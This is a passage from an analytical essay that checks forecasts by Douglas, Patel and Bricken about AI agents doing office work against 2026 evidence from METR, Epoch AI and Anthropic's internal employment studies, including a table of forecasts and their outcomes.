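Patel's December essay has a better example. At a dinner, a biologist told him that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that it isn't worth building a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. Suppose the task takes the biologist 20 hours a year, at $50 an hour. Automating it would save $1,000 a year, half the $2,000 price of one practice task.

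This is a serious problem for the fallback argument, which depends on spreading the cost of training over many workers. Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He even says that a fixed set of skills can't automate a single job. That seems too strong for jobs such as routine claims handling, where thousands of people follow similar procedures and an employer can change the procedure to suit the software.

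He also argued that AI companies wouldn't pay to teach models Excel if they expected models to be able to learn on the job soon. But if training a model for a common job pays for itself within weeks, it makes sense even for a company that expects to need that training for only a year.

At the start of 2026, released models still had fixed weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Companies worked around this problem with longer contexts, searchable notes and small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Google had proposed Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Google had not tested whether it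 could learn new skills in real-world settings.

Douglas nevertheless predicted that continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after release, would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Patel expected a first version that year and human-level learning 5 to 10 years later.

### A bad decade before the benefits

Douglas thought automating office work could leave people worse off for years. He told Patel that models get good at programming and computer use by default, while scientific research and robotics need extra effort. He described a "pretty terrible decade" in which people have lost their jobs, but new medicines haven't arrived and there are too few robots to build more of what people need. Bricken imagined workers with earphones and smart glasses doing physical tasks as an AI instructed them. But Patel thought the average person's wages might rise, because physical work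 would complement cheap AI labour. That would depend partly on how many former office workers were competing for the same physical jobs.

Douglas blamed the delay in robotics mostly on a lack of data, since the internet is full of code but has no comparable record of how people move. He wanted governments to secure computing power, invest in robotics and biology so that the benefits come sooner, and find ways to share the proceeds broadly.

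He also urged them to divide their economies into measurable tasks and track how many of those tasks AI can do. SWE-bench already tests whether models can fix real software bugs, but Douglas knew of no equivalent for tax. A tax office could build one by giving each new model the same 500 past cases and recording how many it settles correctly.

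## What did they predict about agents doing office work, and what has happened?

In March 2024 AI agents had not taken off. Patel suspected that models couldn't stick with a task for hours or weeks, but Douglas blamed a lack of "nines of reliability", meaning the nines in success rates such as 99% or 99.9%. An agent has to get many steps right in a row, so small failure rates add up. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it gets through ten steps about 35% of the time (0.9^10). At 99% per step, it gets through ten steps about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37% of the time. To get through a hundred steps about 90% of the time, it needs 99.9% per step. Each extra nine therefore allows a task about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success.

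Douglas concluded that agents might start working quite suddenly. Models like GPT-4 weren't good enough, but the next increase in size might make agents reliable enough even if the model only got slightly better at predicting text. Bricken mentioned a prize-winning paper led by Rylan Schaeffer that explains apparent jumps in ability in a similar way. If a test requires five correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 60% of the time passes 8% of the time, while a model at 90% passes 59%.

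Patel objected that this was the same problem as the difficulty of long tasks. Douglas agreed, but thought a better success rate on each basic step would solve it. He also complained that academic tests mostly consisted of single problems. He wanted researchers to measure success on tasks lasting minutes, hours and days, because that would show how far a family of jobs could be automated.

By May 2025 Douglas had changed his mind, and he told Patel that reliability was probably not what limited agents. He said they lacked context, struggled with changes across many files, and did badly on vague tasks that required exploration. They were pretty good only when they had a good feedback loop. Bricken still thought the problem was reliability.

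These two explanations overlap because feedback can make an agent more reliable. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its steps, but feedback lets it catch and repair four out of five failures. Its effective success rate is then 98% per step, and it completes ten steps 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that failures are random. Higher reliability per step won't help an agent that has misunderstood what a client wants, because it can carry out every step perfectly and still deliver the wrong thing, and it will probably do so again on the next attempt.

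### Why computer use was supposed to follow coding

Computer use means an agent operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as an office worker would. In 2025 Douglas admitted that he had expected agents to be a little better at this by then, though coding agents were roughly on schedule. He called the shortfall a temporary lapse because he saw no fundamental difference between using a computer and writing software. A developer can turn a screen into tokens, and models could already draw boxes around objects in an image and reason about difficult ideas.

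The remaining technical difficulty was feedback, which Douglas thought was slightly harder to arrange for office work than for mathematics and code. It seems easy enough for some tasks, such as booking a flight, where a trainer could have an agent use a copy of an airline's website and then check the database for the right passenger, date and fare. Scoring a slide presentation for a nervous client would be harder.

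Douglas attributed much of the delay to the labs' priorities. They were growing fast under great time pressure, and they didn't have a thousand people perfecting computer use. It made sense to assign the next available person to coding, which was more valuable and easier to improve. Researchers also liked to work on abilities they admired in themselves. They respected a model that could beat them at AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but didn't much care whether it was better than them at Excel.

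Patel wondered whether early computer-use agents were about as far from a competent office worker as the language models of 2007 were from modern ones. Two earlier guests had told him about a 2007 model trained on two trillion tokens. It was an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from counts of which words have followed the previous few. The work was ahead of its time, but researchers still needed new techniques and far more computing power to build modern language models.

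Douglas's point about tokens doesn't fully answer this. The 2007 model also had data in a suitable form and roughly the right goal, but that wasn't enough. The recent success of RL on code gave him a better reason for optimism, since it is a much closer precedent than anything researchers had in 2007.

Patel then asked whether having no even weakly robust computer-use agents by May 2026 would imply a "2030, or bust" world. The idea is that companies can increase training compute very quickly for a few years, but then run into limits on chips, power and money. So if human-level AI hasn't arrived by about 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls. Douglas said he would be extremely surprised if there were no such agents by then, and would lengthen his timelines.

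He allowed one exception. If coding had become dramatically better while computer use "still sucks", he might conclude that everyone had concentrated on coding. He didn't expect this, because he thought computer use was valuable enough that people would care about it. The exception makes a failure harder to interpret, since a sceptic could see the same result as evidence that RL produces narrow skills. But labs are now buying copied websites and other RL environments on a large scale. Although some of these are for coding, it would be difficult to argue that labs have neglected computer use.

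### Would anyone teach it to do taxes?

Patel asked whether an agent could do his taxes by May 2026, including going through his receipts and deciding which Amazon purchases were business expenses. Douglas answered, "If someone at one of the labs cares about it." Patel said this wasn't a real prediction. He took it to mean that in a year there would be no general agent that could do things beyond its training.

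Bricken thought an agent could generalise to taxes, but would need a memory system and access to all of Patel's accounts. Douglas didn't expect it to file taxes autonomously "with a high degree of trust". He thought it could click through TurboTax, a popular tax program, but might well miss something. He said one person-month of effort would solve the problem.

Douglas was sure that by the end of 2026 agents could reliably handle receipts for company expense reports. He said that doing a whole tax return would still depend on whether someone cared enough to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. He asked Patel how many Americans' taxes Patel would get wrong. Patel said he could manage the median return and would ask when he was unsure, for example, whether an Airbnb stay was for work. Douglas expected agents to be able to raise doubts like this by the end of 2026, though he thought doing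 it all the time would be somewhat tricky for them.

The claim about automation could still be right if each problem takes a person-month. If office work contained 1,000 problems like tax, solving them would take about 83 years of one person's work, which a large company could easily pay for. But the person-month is harder to reconcile with the claim about general models, because a new employee who is good at law, arithmetic and software can learn to do a tax return without a month of specialist help from the people who designed their education. A forecast that depends on someone caring is also hard to disprove, because it fails only if a lab seriously tries and doesn't succeed.

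### The forecasts so far

The table lists the forecasts about agents and office work from the May 2025 interview that had specific dates, with their status as of 5 December 2026. Douglas made most of them.

| Forecast | Due | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents do real work on longer tasks | End of 2025 | "should see" | Met |
| Agents do close to a junior engineer's day of work, or a couple of hours of competent independent work | End of 2025 to May 2026 | "I really do think" | Met on tests, with about even odds of success on a day-long task |
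| An agent applies three effects in a row in Photoshop | May 2026 | "Totally" | Due, but success at coding doesn't settle it |
| Flight booking is solved | May 2026 | "Yeah, totally" | Due, but success at coding doesn't settle it |
| Agents can't yet file taxes with a high degree of trust | May 2026 | "I don't think it'll be able to" | Due; the indirect evidence fits |
| Agents reliably fill in expense reports | End of 2026 | "Absolutely" | Not yet due |
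| Agents reliably do a whole tax return | End of 2026 | Only "if someone cares about it" | Not yet due |
| Agents point out where they are unsure | End of 2026 | Yes, but "somewhat tricky" | Not yet due; early signs are mixed |
| A drop-in white-collar worker exists | May 2027 | "very likely" | Not yet due |
| A drop-in white-collar worker exists | May 2030 | "almost overdetermined" | Not yet due |
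| A severe shortage of computing power for running models | 2027 and 2028 | "highly likely" | Not yet due |

Douglas's later forecast about continual learning in 2026 also has a few weeks left to run.

The shortage matters because a company can't employ an AI worker without chips to run it. Patel cited a forecast that by 2028 there would be computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. Douglas guessed that one H100 could produce 1,000 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion parameters. Patel had seen a paper that put human thought at about 10 tokens a second, so one chip might do the thinking of 100 people, and 100 million chips might do the thinking of 10 billion. Yet Douglas expected perhaps "tens of millions of geniuses in a data center". The two figures differ by a factor of at least 100, and any such estimate depends heavily on the size of the models and how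 many tokens they need for a piece of work.

### A day of programming

The evaluation organisation METR now measures roughly what Douglas asked for in 2024. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

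Working back from 27 hours at that rate gives a horizon of about eight and a half hours in May 2026. This is a rough estimate, partly because the tasks have changed, but it is close to the day of work Douglas predicted. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a junior engineer would probably take longer.

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. It also found that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

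Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most employers. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate. It would complete an eight-hour task about 81% of the time, but a 40-hour week of work only 36% of the time. To be 99% reliable, it would be limited to tasks of about 23 minutes. Real mistakes are not spread so evenly, and a person or a test can catch many of them, but the nines of reliability that Douglas talked about in 2024 still matter.

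METR mostly tests agents on software tasks, so its results provide little evidence about how well they use Photoshop or book flights. A fair test of the second forecast would be to have an agent attempt a hundred bookings on live websites, with cookie notices and fares that sell out partway through, and count how many it gets right without help.

### From test scores to dependable work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own research. None of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

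In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Douglas's 2025 explanation fits these weaknesses better than his 2024 one. It is hard to build a feedback loop that rewards a model for noticing what matters, and one unlucky step in a hundred doesn't explain a report that misses the main finding. Epoch's sample is small and it set its own standards, but these tasks are closer to office work than a programming contest is.

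The largest body of evidence on everyday use comes from inside Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that staff produced more code per person, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, adds that engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found a large rise in added code after adoption. People deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. Because engineers weren't assigned agents at random, part of the difference may reflect who chose to use them.

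These agents need a lot of supervision. In interactive sessions, they spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person's input, and employees spent 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%. Employees can't read everything the agents produce. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the study's estimate that reading the output of a week's agent use would take 424 hours in engineering and research, more than the 168 hours in a week. For finance and accounting the figure was 43 hours, slightly more than a normal working week.

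Bricken anticipated this in 2025, when he told Patel that generating work might become so easy that the bottleneck would be whether a person could verify it. He suggested scoring work automatically, or launching 100 agents and giving more weight to a finding that 20 of them reached separately. The second idea is weaker than it looks, since 20 copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Checking agents' work would be easier if they knew when to ask for help, as Patel wanted for his taxes. Agents at Anthropic do ask, but an engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that they raise small requests and real emergencies with the same level of concern. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes a chief investment officer who found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. None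 of this directly tests whether agents can flag their doubts, but Douglas was probably right to call it tricky.

### Fewer junior hires, few layoffs

So far, the main change at Anthropic is in whom it hires. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

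But the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, 21 juniors out of 100 would have become 42 out of 300, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior employees. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that outside researchers questioned the study's framing and the motives behind it ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

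Hochstein points out that managers now want judgement and the ability to work autonomously. Juniors traditionally carry out well-defined tasks, which agents have become good at. Managers still want people for more open-ended work, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet treat its own models as drop-in replacements for experienced staff.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 other companies that use Claude, finds a similar pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. By Huxiu's account, two-thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, and nine had cut outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Only two had eliminated jobs through automation and laid people off. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI. As Anthropic customers, these companies probably adopted AI earlier than most.

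If a company doesn't hire a fifth accountant because four can do the work, it has automated some of an accountant's job without replacing any particular accountant. That still matters to the person who would have been hired. It could also be an early stage of what Douglas predicted, since cutting recruitment is easier than sacking people. But a company can do this without an AI that can do the whole job.

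National figures showed little effect of AI on unemployment by mid-2026. In March, Anthropic found no systematic increase in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations since late 2022, though it saw suggestive evidence of slower hiring of young people. In July, Fortune (2026) reported an updated analysis by Anthropic economist Peter McCrory, which again found that exposed workers' position had not worsened relative to that of other workers. McCrory pointed out that Claude didn't handle all the tasks of any single job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations.

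He also wrote that he didn't expect AI to have made unemployment noticeably higher a year later, in July 2027. His colleague Douglas thinks a drop-in white-collar worker is very likely by May 2027. Both could be right if such a worker arrives that spring and employers take more than a few weeks to start using it.
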